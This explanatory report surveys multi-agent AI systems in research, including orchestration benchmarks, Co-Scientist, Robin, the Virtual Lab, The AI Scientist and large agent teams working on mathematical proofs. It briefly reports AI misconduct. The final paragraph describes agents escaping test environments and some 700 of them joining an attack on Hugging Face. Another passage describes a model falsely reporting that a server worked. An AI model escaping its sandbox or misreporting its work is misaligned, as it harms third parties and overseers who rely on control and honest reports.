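|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

In financial analysis, the orchestrated team raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%. A single agent ran its searches one after another and didn't search widely enough. The orchestrator assigned regulatory news, company filings and effects on operations to three separate agents, which worked in parallel, and then combined their findings.

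The *Minecraft* tasks usually consist of steps that must be done in order. To make a wall out of a stone called diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, an inventory check to a second and the crafting to a third, although every agent could already see the inventory. Only the crafting needed to be a separate job.

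Across all the teams and benchmarks, the average change was −0.3%. Teams lost mainly because they used so much of their token budget on coordination. Every system had an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt. A single agent took about 7 turns, at roughly 670 tokens each, while an orchestrated team took about 28, at roughly 170 tokens each. A research project would have a far larger budget, so its agents might be able to coordinate and still have enough tokens to think for longer on each turn.

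A single agent can also see everything it has done so far, while team members rely on short messages that may leave out an important detail.

### How errors spread through a team

Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2 times when agents worked separately, compared with 4.4 times when an orchestrator checked their work. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. Task failure rates differed much less, averaging 63.0% for separate agents, 53.7% for orchestrated teams and 53.4% for single agents. Central checking therefore helped, but it only brought the team back to about the level of one agent. Because the separate agents didn't vote, their poor results aren't evidence against MAKER's method.

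An early error can do more damage when later jobs depend on it. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) divides a decision about value-added tax into five jobs, starting with classifying the product. A wrong classification can mislead the agents that work out which country's rules apply, the rate and any exemptions. If each of five jobs were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, the whole decision would be right about 77% of the time. That figure could be as high as 95% if all the errors fell on the same difficult cases, or below 77% if the handoffs introduced new errors. A developer therefore can't predict how well a team will perform just by testing its members separately.

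Agents often correct their own mistakes before anyone else sees them. *MASIF* (2026) studied how multi-agent systems handled errors that arose while they were working. Excluding trivial cases such as repeated work, the agent repaired its own error in 20.3% of cases and found a way around it in 14.3%, two of the most common outcomes. This is a point in favour of using fairly capable systems, because a program that only predicts protein structures, for example, can't notice that it has misunderstood a request.

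### How far the comparison can be trusted

Kim and colleagues find that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent scores above about 45%, because there is less room for improvement to offset the overhead of coordination. The table shows exceptions both above and below that threshold. Agents debating as equals did slightly better than a single agent on the office tasks, where the single agent scored 62.9%. Orchestrated teams did much worse than a single agent on the command-line tasks, even though the single agent scored only 34.4%.

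The threshold also makes the contrast between finance and *Minecraft* harder to interpret, because the *Minecraft* tasks were both harder to divide and easier for a single agent. The logs provide convincing evidence of why dividing the *Minecraft* tasks was wasteful, but they don't show how much of the 70% loss came from that waste and how much from starting with a better single agent.

The statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to all these results explains only about 37% of the variation in held-out scores (R² = 0.373). It is better at ranking the arrangements, and it correctly predicted the best one in 87% of held-out cases. But the software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks each, and a typical score there is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

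The strongest models in the main experiment, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also getting old, as all three date from 2025. Current models would score above 45% on more of these tasks, leaving fewer on which a team should help. But they can also attempt harder tasks on which a single agent still fails most of the time, and research includes many such tasks.

### Why more discussion can make things worse

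In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of agents from one to eight. All the agents ran on the same model but had different personalities and areas of expertise. They spoke in turn for three rounds, each seeing everything said before, and the first agent then gave the final answer. As the group grew, performance often rose to a peak and then fell with models of about 70 billion parameters, but only fell with models of 7 or 8 billion.

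Accuracy fell most on logical problems. Going from one agent to eight lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 Meta model, by about 27 percentage points, because one agent's mistake could mislead every agent after it. Philosophy problems were less affected, since in a large group many agents repeated the correct answer and outweighed earlier confusion.

Li and colleagues padded all the conversations to the same length to check that long ones weren't the cause. Qwen2.5-72B still did best in abstract algebra with four agents, scoring 72.55%, and fell to 64.71% with eight. Each figure comes from 17 questions asked three times, so the difference is four answers out of 51. The general pattern across subjects and models is more convincing than the exact number of agents at which any one score peaks.

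Small models did badly here, although a small model had completed a million moves in MAKER. MAKER probably succeeded because its agents never saw one another's votes, so one agent's mistake couldn't mislead the next. Its agents also had much easier questions. Li and colleagues tested groups that discussed a whole problem rather than dividing it, so their results are more a reason for caution about group discussion than about the division of labour. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its theory fits MAKER's structure of small, separately checked steps, but doesn't cover general debate, where an agent can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

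### Small models directing larger ones

A collection with no generally intelligent member may need a limited system that can divide the work among the others. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to direct search engines, code tools and other models, including GPT-5. They rewarded it for answering correctly, keeping costs low and following users' preferences about which tools to use.

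On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many subjects, the trained orchestrator scored 37.1%. GPT-5 with search and code tools scored 35.1% and cost about three times as much. Before training, the small model scored 4.7% with those tools alone and 30.6% when it could also call other models, largely because it kept passing questions to GPT-5. When GPT-5 acted as orchestrator, it gave most of the work to the weaker GPT-5 mini and scored 21.2%.

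A small model can evidently learn to delegate, and a much stronger model may be bad at it without training. But most of the improvement from 4.7% to 37.1% came from access to stronger models. When Su and colleagues replaced the available models with a weaker set that the orchestrator hadn't seen in training and that didn't include GPT-5, its score fell to 22.0%. It still beat every other orchestrator they tried.

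Yejin Choi, one of the researchers, has since co-founded Noeri. Clark reports that the company has raised $110 million to build many small, specialised models. Noeri says its founders' work showed that a small model directing others can outperform frontier models at a fraction of the cost. This claim is true of the exam, but the models giving the answers included a frontier model.

Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two trained orchestrators that direct models more powerful than themselves, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The faster one, Fugu, chooses which model should take the next turn, rather like Drexler's lookup for matching requests to services, but doesn't divide the work. Fugu-Ultra writes a plan of up to five steps, assigns each to a model and decides which earlier results that model may see. It keeps the models partly isolated because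 they otherwise tend to follow the approach of whichever one starts first.

On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of difficult software problems, Fugu-Ultra scored 73.7%, compared with 69.2% for the best single model. Fugu scored 59.0%, well below what it would have scored by sending every problem to that model. Part of Fugu-Ultra's advantage seems to come from having one model check another. In one task, GPT-5.5 built a server and reported that it was working, but Claude Opus 4.8 discovered that the test had reached a different server left running by mistake.

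Sakana AI also ran a test closer to research, giving each system 123 experiments to improve the training of a small language model. Fugu-Ultra reached an average error of 0.9774, compared with 0.9781 for the best single model. The gap is less than half of the 0.0019 by which Fugu-Ultra's own results typically varied over three runs. Sakana AI presents the result as a win, but on this evidence the orchestrator did about as well as one good agent. Each experiment depended on what the earlier ones had found, so there was less to gain from dividing the work than in financial analysis.

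Kim and colleagues found that strong workers matter more than a strong orchestrator, at least for web research. Whether the models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, a weak orchestrator directing strong workers beat a strong orchestrator directing weak ones. With Anthropic's models only, it also beat a strong orchestrator directing strong workers, by 42% to 32%.

These results suggest that the orchestrator need not be the most general member of a team. They don't show that a team can do without a general member, because a small orchestrator can give a worker the whole problem and leave the planning to that worker.

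### Which parts of research to divide

Literature searches are probably the easiest part of research to divide, because they resemble the financial analysis. For the cancer test, separate agents could read about tumour DNA, proteins and the cost of trials, and a late or mistaken report from one agent needn't delay the others. Testing thousands of samples by a fixed protocol is more like Towers of Hanoi. Small models or ordinary programs could do it, with votes or repeat measurements to catch errors. Generating candidate designs is also easy to divide if a cheap and reliable test can reject the bad ones.

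Diagnosing a failed experiment is much harder to divide because the team has to interpret each test's result before choosing the next test. Several agents can propose explanations separately, which may prevent them all from making the same mistake, but one agent should probably keep the whole history and decide what to do next. Splitting that job among specialists would risk repeating what happened in *Minecraft*.

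A capable planner wouldn't have to be involved all the time. Once it had written a good protocol for one blood test, limited systems could follow it for hundreds of others and call the planner only when something unexpected happened. This could make a research organisation much cheaper.

The planner could be a person, but PASTA leaves very little room for people. It could also be a small model that calls a stronger one when needed. The experiments with small orchestrators suggest that combining many limited systems with a few strong ones is quite practical, but they give much less reason to expect that developers could remove the strong ones. A direct test would compare one strong agent with a small trained orchestrator that could call only narrow tools and other small models, giving both the same open-ended research problem and budget.

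## What systems of specialised agents and narrow tools have achieved

Co-Scientist, Robin, the Virtual Lab and The AI Scientist are four of the best-known collections of agents and tools that have been tried on real scientific problems. In each, a general-purpose language model reads the literature, chooses what to try and interprets the results. Narrow tools do calculations that a language model couldn't do by reading and writing alone. People chose every topic and did all the laboratory work.

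### Co-Scientist and its tournament of ideas

Google's Co-Scientist, presented in *Nature* in May 2026, proposes hypotheses for scientists to test. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language, and a supervisor agent divides the work among six others, described in Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026). One generates ideas from the literature, and a second groups similar ideas so that the search covers a wider range. A third looks for errors and checks whether each idea is new. A fourth then compares ideas in pairs, sometimes by simulating a debate, and a fifth combines and revises the winners. The sixth looks for lessons in the debates and writes the final proposal.

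The ranking uses Elo ratings, as chess federations do. In the standard version, an idea with rating *A* should beat one with rating *B* with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)), so a lead of 200 points means winning about three comparisons in four. A win raises an idea's rating, and an unexpected win raises it more. The ratings agree fairly well with experts' preferences, but the same model writes, criticises and judges the ideas. An idea could win because it fits the model's biases, and the tournament doesn't test whether a drug works.

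People made many of the choices in the leukaemia test. Co-Scientist picked 30 existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive cancer of the white blood cells. Oncologists narrowed the list, and a laboratory tested five of the drugs on cancer cells. Three had some effect and one looked especially promising, according to an article by a computing dean at RMIT University that Stuff republished. The dean adds that nobody compared these choices with those of the narrow drug-repurposing programs that computational biologists have developed over decades. The test therefore can't show whether a general-purpose model chose better than those programs would have.

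Another test did compare Co-Scientist with a human expert. Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs to treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He chose two from his own reading, and Co-Scientist chose three. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that neither of Peltz's drugs helped in tests on live human liver cells, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and promoted cell regeneration. But five drugs is a very small sample. If two of the five work, dividing the drugs at random into lists of two and three would put both on Co-Scientist's list 30% of the time.

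In the most striking result, Google's Co-Scientist rediscovered how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working this out, and found that some of the bacteria acquire tails from viruses, which help them jump between host species. Before the team published this, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, and within two days it returned five explanations with his own at the top. He was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, which it did not.

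A good hypothesis could have saved the team years, but not the whole decade, because they also had to do the experiments that showed it was right. Penadés recognised the correct explanation because he already knew the answer, but a team that didn't know it would have had five explanations to test.

Co-Scientist contains little narrow AI. Its specialised agents all run on Google's general-purpose Gemini model and differ mostly in their instructions. They can search the web and databases of proteins and drug-like molecules. Google has also connected the system to AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, but only in selected collaborations.

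### Robin reads its own data

Robin, which *Nature* published alongside Co-Scientist, also analyses experimental results and uses them to propose new experiments. FutureHouse, a non-profit, built it from three agents. Crow searches the literature, Falcon evaluates candidate drugs in more depth, and Finch analyses data.

People chose the disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes how Robin used Crow's review to suggest a target. A layer of cells at the back of the eye normally swallows debris, and a drug that helped it do this might slow the disease. Falcon assessed possible drugs, and people tested ten of them in the laboratory, although the article in Stuff reports five. Finch found that a compound called Y-27632 made the cells swallow more.

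Robin then proposed an experiment to find out which genes the compound affected. People ran it, and Finch found higher activity in the gene for ABCA1, a pump that moves fats out of cells. In a second round of drug tests, the best result came from ripasudil, which doctors already use for glaucoma.

Ripasudil was probably not a very original suggestion. It blocks the same enzyme as Y-27632, so once Y-27632 had worked, a pharmacologist might well have tried a similar drug that was already used in the eye. Robin's later suggestion, KL001, seems more original. It is an experimental drug that alters the daily rhythm of cells, and FutureHouse knows of nobody who had suggested it for this disease before. Either drug would still need further preclinical tests and clinical trials.

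Accounts differ on how much people contributed. Rodriques and colleagues write that Robin produced all the hypotheses, choices of experiment and data analyses, and that people did only the physical work. The RMIT dean writes in Stuff that the scientists overrode several of Robin's proposed experiments and that the data-analysis agent relied heavily on human-written prompts. If so, people supplied some of the judgement as well as the labour, and rejecting even one bad experiment can save a project months.

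Robin's literature agents did better at their job than general-purpose language models without the same set-up, but its data-analysis agent did less well on questions about statistics and bioinformatics. The agents ran on two general-purpose models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about both systems. Those models date from the first half of 2025 and are far behind the current best. A collection of agents evidently doesn't need the strongest available model to find a plausible drug candidate, at least when scientists are there to correct it.

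### The Virtual Lab and its narrow tools

Narrow AI systems matter much more in the Virtual Lab, which researchers at Stanford University and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub published in 2025. They asked it to design proteins that bind to new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. A "principal investigator" agent received the problem and created other agents to act as an immunologist, a computational biologist and a machine-learning specialist. A critic agent looked for mistakes. All the agents ran on a large language model and worked through a series of meetings. Stanford slides show several meetings running in parallel, with the system merging their summaries into one answer.

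The agents decided early on to design nanobodies, which are small fragments of antibodies, reasoning that programs can model small proteins more reliably than large ones (Stanford University, *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems*, 2025). So the general-purpose model chose its scientific approach partly to suit the narrow tools.

*Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that started with four known nanobodies and looked for useful mutations. A program called ESM estimated whether each mutated protein was plausible and stable. AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold for groups of proteins, predicted how the nanobody would fit against the virus's spike protein. Rosetta estimated how strongly the two would bind. The agents combined the three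 results into a weighted score and used it to choose candidates for the next round.

ESM is a language model trained on protein sequences, so it can score a mutation but can't discuss it. A chatbot can discuss whether binding energy matters, but it needs a program like Rosetta to estimate that energy.

The process produced 92 designs in a few days, which John Pak's laboratory at the Biohub made and tested. More than 90% came out as soluble proteins when bacteria produced them, so the mutations hadn't ruined the basic structure. Two were especially promising. One bound to two recent variants, JN.1 and KP.3. The other bound to JN.1, although the nanobody it was derived from couldn't. Both also bound to the original Wuhan strain. Binding to a virus doesn't necessarily stop it from infecting cells, so a treatment would require much more testing.

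People wrote only about 1% of the words in the project's discussions, according to CZ Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food*, but that figure understates their contribution. They chose the problem, ruled out ideas that would be impractical to test, and built tools into the system when the agents asked for them. Giving an agent access to a program takes very few words but may decide whether the project works.

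Pak and James Zou found that agents with different roles did better than one agent working alone. Kim, Kwon and colleagues add that groups of agents without specialities debated repetitively and often failed to settle on a good strategy. Neither account includes scores. Kim, Gu and colleagues gave teams and single agents equal budgets on other tasks and found that teams did no better on average, so a similar comparison for nanobodies would be useful.

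### Whole papers from The AI Scientist

Machine-learning experiments can usually run entirely on computers, so an AI system can do them without a laboratory. The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI and its university partners, takes a research topic and produces a finished paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

It first collects ideas and searches the literature to discard those that are too similar to existing work. In its more open-ended mode, it writes its own code and tries many versions of an experiment, building on the best ones at each stage. It starts with a basic working version, adjusts the settings, runs the main experiments and then removes parts of the method to see which matter. It keeps notes as it goes, uses them to write the paper, and searches for citations. An automated reviewer then gives the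 paper five separate reviews and a final verdict.

The developers tested the system at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave it the workshop's theme, unexpected failures and limits of deep learning. People selected the most promising outputs at each stage and ended up with three papers, which they didn't edit. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 submissions came from AI but not which ones.

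One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average needed for acceptance. The developers withdrew it, as they had planned to do with any AI paper, but the organisers said they would otherwise very probably have accepted it. The other two papers fell short. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the developers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

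Yamada and colleagues argue that the system would have written the same papers without human selection, along with others and at greater cost. That's true, but somebody would still have had to find the good ones. Their automated reviewer matches human reviewers on balanced accuracy (the average of the share of good papers accepted and the share of bad papers rejected), with both scoring 66%, but it is worse at screening out bad papers. For papers from 2025, it accepted 52% of those the conference had rejected, while human reviewers in an earlier experiment made this mistake 17% of the time. The human reviewers made the opposite mistake more often, rejecting 52% of good papers compared with the program's 17%.

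Suppose The AI Scientist writes 100 papers and ten of them deserve acceptance. At those rates, the automated reviewer would accept about eight of the ten and about 47 of the other 90. Human reviewers would accept five of the good papers and 15 of the bad ones. The automated reviewer would be useful for keeping most of the good papers, but a reader would still have to go through about 55 papers to find the eight good ones.

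The system's other weaknesses included naive ideas, code that didn't do what the paper described, and inaccurate citations. Some of these have probably become less common with newer models. When the developers ran the same system with a series of language models, the newer ones wrote papers that the automated reviewer rated higher. Allowing more experiments also helped. The gains from newer models suggest that much of the improvement comes from the general-purpose model at the centre rather than from better ways of arranging its work.

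### What AlphaFold does, and what it leaves out

All four systems relied on a general-purpose model to reach their results. But narrow systems have also made discoveries, some of them long before language models existed. Yamada and colleagues mention programs that identified chemical structures, found mathematical proofs and discovered new materials. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) point out in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that computers have been generating and testing scientific hypotheses for more than twenty years.

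AlphaFold is probably the best example of how much a narrow system can do. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists used to work out these shapes by laborious methods such as X-ray crystallography. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence. If nobody has measured that protein's shape before, the prediction is a new scientific result, produced without a language model.

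AlphaFold also estimates how reliable each part of a prediction is, so a biologist can trust the confident parts and use another method for the rest. Google DeepMind researchers consider this one of the main reasons scientists value it. They say nobody has worked out how to get equally reliable estimates for open-ended scientific reasoning, which makes it harder to know when to trust the language models that use AlphaFold.

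But AlphaFold can do only the kind of task its developers built it for. A biologist has to decide which protein is worth studying, and then work out what its shape explains. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, similarly describes earlier machine-learning systems as useful for the problems their designers had in mind but rarely for others.

The same division of labour appears in the Virtual Lab. Once the agents had connected ESM, AlphaFold-Multimer and Rosetta, those programs could have gone on scoring mutations without a language model. A protein engineer could also have connected them by hand. The general-purpose model was needed to choose these tools, and it or a person would be needed again for a different problem. A collection of only narrow systems can therefore get new results within a plan made by a person or a general-purpose model, but these examples give no reason to think it could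 make the plan itself.

### What people still did

People chose the question in all four projects, even if they only named a disease or a workshop theme. This may be one of the easier steps to automate, because The AI Scientist already generates its own ideas within a theme. But choosing between a treatment for blindness and one for leukaemia also depends on what people want, and they may prefer to make that decision themselves.

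People also chose among the results. Oncologists shortened Co-Scientist's list of drugs, scientists overrode some of Robin's experiments, and The AI Scientist's developers selected its most promising work. This judgement is harder to automate, since one mistake can ruin a long piece of reasoning. Vivek Natarajan, who helps to lead Co-Scientist, told Google DeepMind that a single invented claim on page ten could invalidate a whole report, and finding it may take an expert. In a survey of 637 scientists that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

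People have less of this work to do when a program can score the results. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, uses language models to write many candidate algorithms, keeps the ones that score best and produces new versions of them. It has helped to design Google's computer chips, and it runs unattended once somebody has written the problem as code and supplied a way to measure success. If it were used to search for a new catalyst, somebody would still have to make the best candidate and test it.

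All three of the biology projects relied on people to do such tests. Skilled laboratory workers also know things they've never written down, such as how to get a difficult cell line to grow. Google DeepMind describes one way to pass some of this knowledge to agents, using "skills", which are short text files that explain how to do a particular job. Laboratories can also give agents their old notebooks, which might contain the records of failed experiments that Reed considers missing from published science, although notebooks only include what somebody thought to write down.

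### What automated laboratories can do

In an automated or "self-driving" laboratory, an AI system chooses experiments and robots carry them out. Connecting Robin to such a laboratory would be a natural next step, because Robin already proposes the experiments and reads the data. People would no longer have to run each test and give Robin the results.

The robots can already do some useful work, although the best agent in the SciUniverse tests failed more than half of its tasks. Google DeepMind and companies such as Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences are investing in robotic laboratories. DeepMind says these laboratories suit only some fields, cost a lot to build and are at an early stage. The US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a national network of them.

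For now, AI systems can propose experiments much faster than anyone can do them. Gusev and Bernal Neira ran groups of coding agents in six fields, and in one field the agents proposed laboratory experiments that nobody had yet done. Robots would help with this backlog, but they would also have to handle whatever the next project needed. A laboratory built to test drugs on retinal cells could run Robin's second round of experiments as easily as its first, but it would need new equipment if Robin proposed experiments on a living eye.

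## What large teams running one model have achieved

Co-Scientist, Robin and the Virtual Lab each have a handful of agents with set roles. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic tried much larger teams, from dozens of agents to about 10,000. The agents in each team ran on the same language model and differed mainly in their assigned jobs. Most of the projects were in mathematics, where a computer can verify a result by checking every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean.

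| Project | Agents | Time | Output tokens | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros of the zeta function | about 60 | a day and a half | 31 million, including an earlier attempt | other agents, mathematicians, Lean |
| Navier–Stokes equations | about 10,000 | 88 hours | about 130 billion | Lean |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, first run | dozens | 11 days | about 6 billion | other agents, Lean |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, second run | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | about 2 billion | Lean |
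| Brain-cell data | 1,946 | 32 minutes | – | experts compared reports |

### Searching for a new idea

In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had made progress related to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The conjecture is that all the function's important zeros lie on one line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2%. A proof of the hypothesis itself, also found with AI, followed in November.

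Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the whole hypothesis. Claude's first 650 ideas all failed. When he asked again, one copy of Claude launched and coordinated about 60 others. Each worked alone, saw only a written brief and the files it was told to read, and sent back a report.

Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude compiled from the logs, sorts these agents by what they contributed. Two found the main ideas. Thirty made attempts that failed or went unused, and thirteen looked for mistakes in other agents' work. The other fifteen produced supporting material and side results, searched the literature and wrote the paper.

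One agent's failed attempt to construct an object that would prove the hypothesis later turned out to be useful. The agent reported that the natural candidate had many negative eigenvalues (numbers that summarise how a matrix behaves), where a proof needed none. Twelve hours later, the coordinator suggested that counting negative eigenvalues might give a limit on how many zeros could lie off the line, and gave this idea to a new agent, E2. E2 found that the relevant count was always zero, which made the idea useless, and counted positive eigenvalues instead.

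In outline, E2 uses the prime numbers to build a matrix in which each zero on the line accounts for at most one positive eigenvalue, and so does each *pair* of zeros off the line. If *L* of *N* zeros are on the line, then (*N* − *L*)/2 pairs are off it, so the matrix has at most *L* + (*N* − *L*)/2 = (*N* + *L*)/2 positive eigenvalues. A calculation with primes shows that it has at least ¾*N*. Therefore *L* ≥ *N*/2, which means at least half the zeros are on the line.

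The one-half result already beat the record of 41.6%. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026), a transcript of E2's work, shows that E2 took about three and a half hours and had no internet access. Sumner then told the coordinator to push for two thirds. Another agent reached two thirds in about three hours with a sharper inequality and a five-line proof, although the coordinator had told it to look elsewhere. A referee agent that saw only the statement of the inequality proved it again in under two minutes, so the hard part had been finding the inequality.

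Meanwhile, three referee agents had tried to refute different steps of E2's argument. One found a gap in the write-up and proposed a repair, which a fourth agent made rigorous. Even so, a later referee estimated only about a 40% chance that the two-thirds result was right. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians then studied the paper, and Claude and another employee wrote a version in Lean, which confirmed the result.

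Sumner's messages were mostly encouragement, but he also decided when to start new rounds of work and set the target of two thirds. He suggested a few mathematical starting points, but none proved useful.

OpenAI used a team of agents more than a hundred times as large to work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents constructed a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up while its total energy stays finite. This resolves one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, though it leaves open whether a flow can break down without an outside force.

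OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another. It asked some groups to prove that fluid flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents also worked on an easier problem, the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. They solved a version with no outside force in about 50 hours.

OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They used Codex, the company's coding agent, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. One researcher, Dan Roberts, compared this to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished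 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or about 48,000 per message. They evidently did a lot of work between messages, unlike the small teams that Kim, Gu and colleagues tested, which spent much of their budget on coordination. OpenAI executives put the project's cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

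It's hard to say how much the number of agents mattered. OpenAI switched to a further trained version of its model during the project, so the larger group of agents also had a better model, as well as the Euler solution. The researchers had started work because of a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had proved that the Euler equations can break down with an outside force. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the pair had worked together for about a year, using Claude and Codex. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before it was released, though it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

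### Dividing up a known proof

In September, Anthropic published a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. The agents had an existing proof to work from, published by Andrew Wiles in 1995, but Lean requires every step, including those a mathematician would skip as obvious. The Lean proof had 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

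Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and duplicated one another's work, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026). Anthropic succeeded after moving the agents to Prove2Me, a platform designed by researchers at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each theorem to the smaller theorems it depends on. Agents could use it to find an unproved theorem that was ready to work on, split a theorem into smaller ones, or search for results other agents had already proved.

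Reusing earlier work could save a lot of time. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, describes a step the agents expected to take weeks. One agent finished it in two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because a proof it had written earlier already contained the hardest part.

Lean can confirm a proof, but it doesn't detect when an agent is trying to prove a false statement. Other agents therefore usually checked each statement before anyone started work on it. On the last day, a reviewer passed a false lemma, but before anyone tried to prove it, another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about. People occasionally suggested priorities, such as finishing one theorem soon, but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

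In November, Anthropic repeated the project with 1,000 agents and no researcher directing them. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers (Martin 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). The agents used an ordinary database instead of Prove2Me to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. Each agent had its own virtual machine, because more than half of the earlier 100-agent runs on a shared machine had run out of memory, disk space or processing power. Nineteen automatic reminders encouraged the lead to keep going, much as Sumner had done in the zeta project.

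The second team finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first. It used a third as many tokens, and its proof was a seventh as long. But it had a newer model and started with some of the planning already done. Anthropic gave it a list of 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, along with a one-sentence sketch of the approach, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the first version.

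A rough calculation suggests that the extra agents were not very busy. If the first team had 50 members, each wrote an average of about 450,000 tokens an hour, compared with about 70,000 for each member of the second team. Many of the 999 helpers may have spent much of the run waiting for a task, for Lean or for another agent's result. This would fit Trammell's point that adding researchers helps less when some steps have to wait for others.

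Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, thinks we learned nothing new about mathematics from the first run but a great deal about formalisation, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The two runs are good evidence that agents can carry out a very large plan once they have a reliable way to share progress, but much weaker evidence that a team of agents could have come up with Wiles's proof.

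### Reading in parallel

Some biological research also involves a lot of work that agents can do in parallel. In October, OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* announced such a project with Scripps Research and the biotechnology company PerturbAI. The three organizations wanted to explain the results of an experiment that had disrupted 1,947 disease-related genes in mouse brains and recorded the effects across more than 7.7 million cells.

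According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026), the agents examined how cells had responded, searched for relevant papers and connected the responses to what they found. The system then combined their findings into a graph linking genes, cell responses and possible biological mechanisms. In one case, disrupting the gene *Dctn1* increased the activity of genes involved in making cholesterol. The researchers suggested a possible connection between cholesterol transport and the degeneration of nerve cells, but this still needs laboratory tests.

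EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) reports that the analysis used 1,946 agents running GPT-Rosalind, an OpenAI model. The researchers estimated that a person doing the same work one item at a time would need months to a year. They based this estimate on assumed reading times and didn't time any human researchers.

Experts compared the team's reports with a single agent's, reading 20 pairs without knowing which was which. In 60 judgements, they preferred the team's report 45 times and the single agent's 10 times, with five ties. This clear preference doesn't show that the team's explanations were more often right. The team also read far more. In the largest task, it cited more than 700 sources, while the single agent cited 11. A single agent that kept reading for much longer might have written an equally good report, though it would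 have taken far more than 32 minutes.

### More results than people can review

Sergey Gusev and David Bernal Neira, researchers at Purdue University, wanted to know what teams would do with much less direction. They were partly responding to an incident in July, when OpenAI agents escaped from their test environments during a security exercise and turned an online service into an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents appeared on the board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to do this. Gusev and Bernal Neira asked what similar agents could do if somebody gave them a worthwhile problem.

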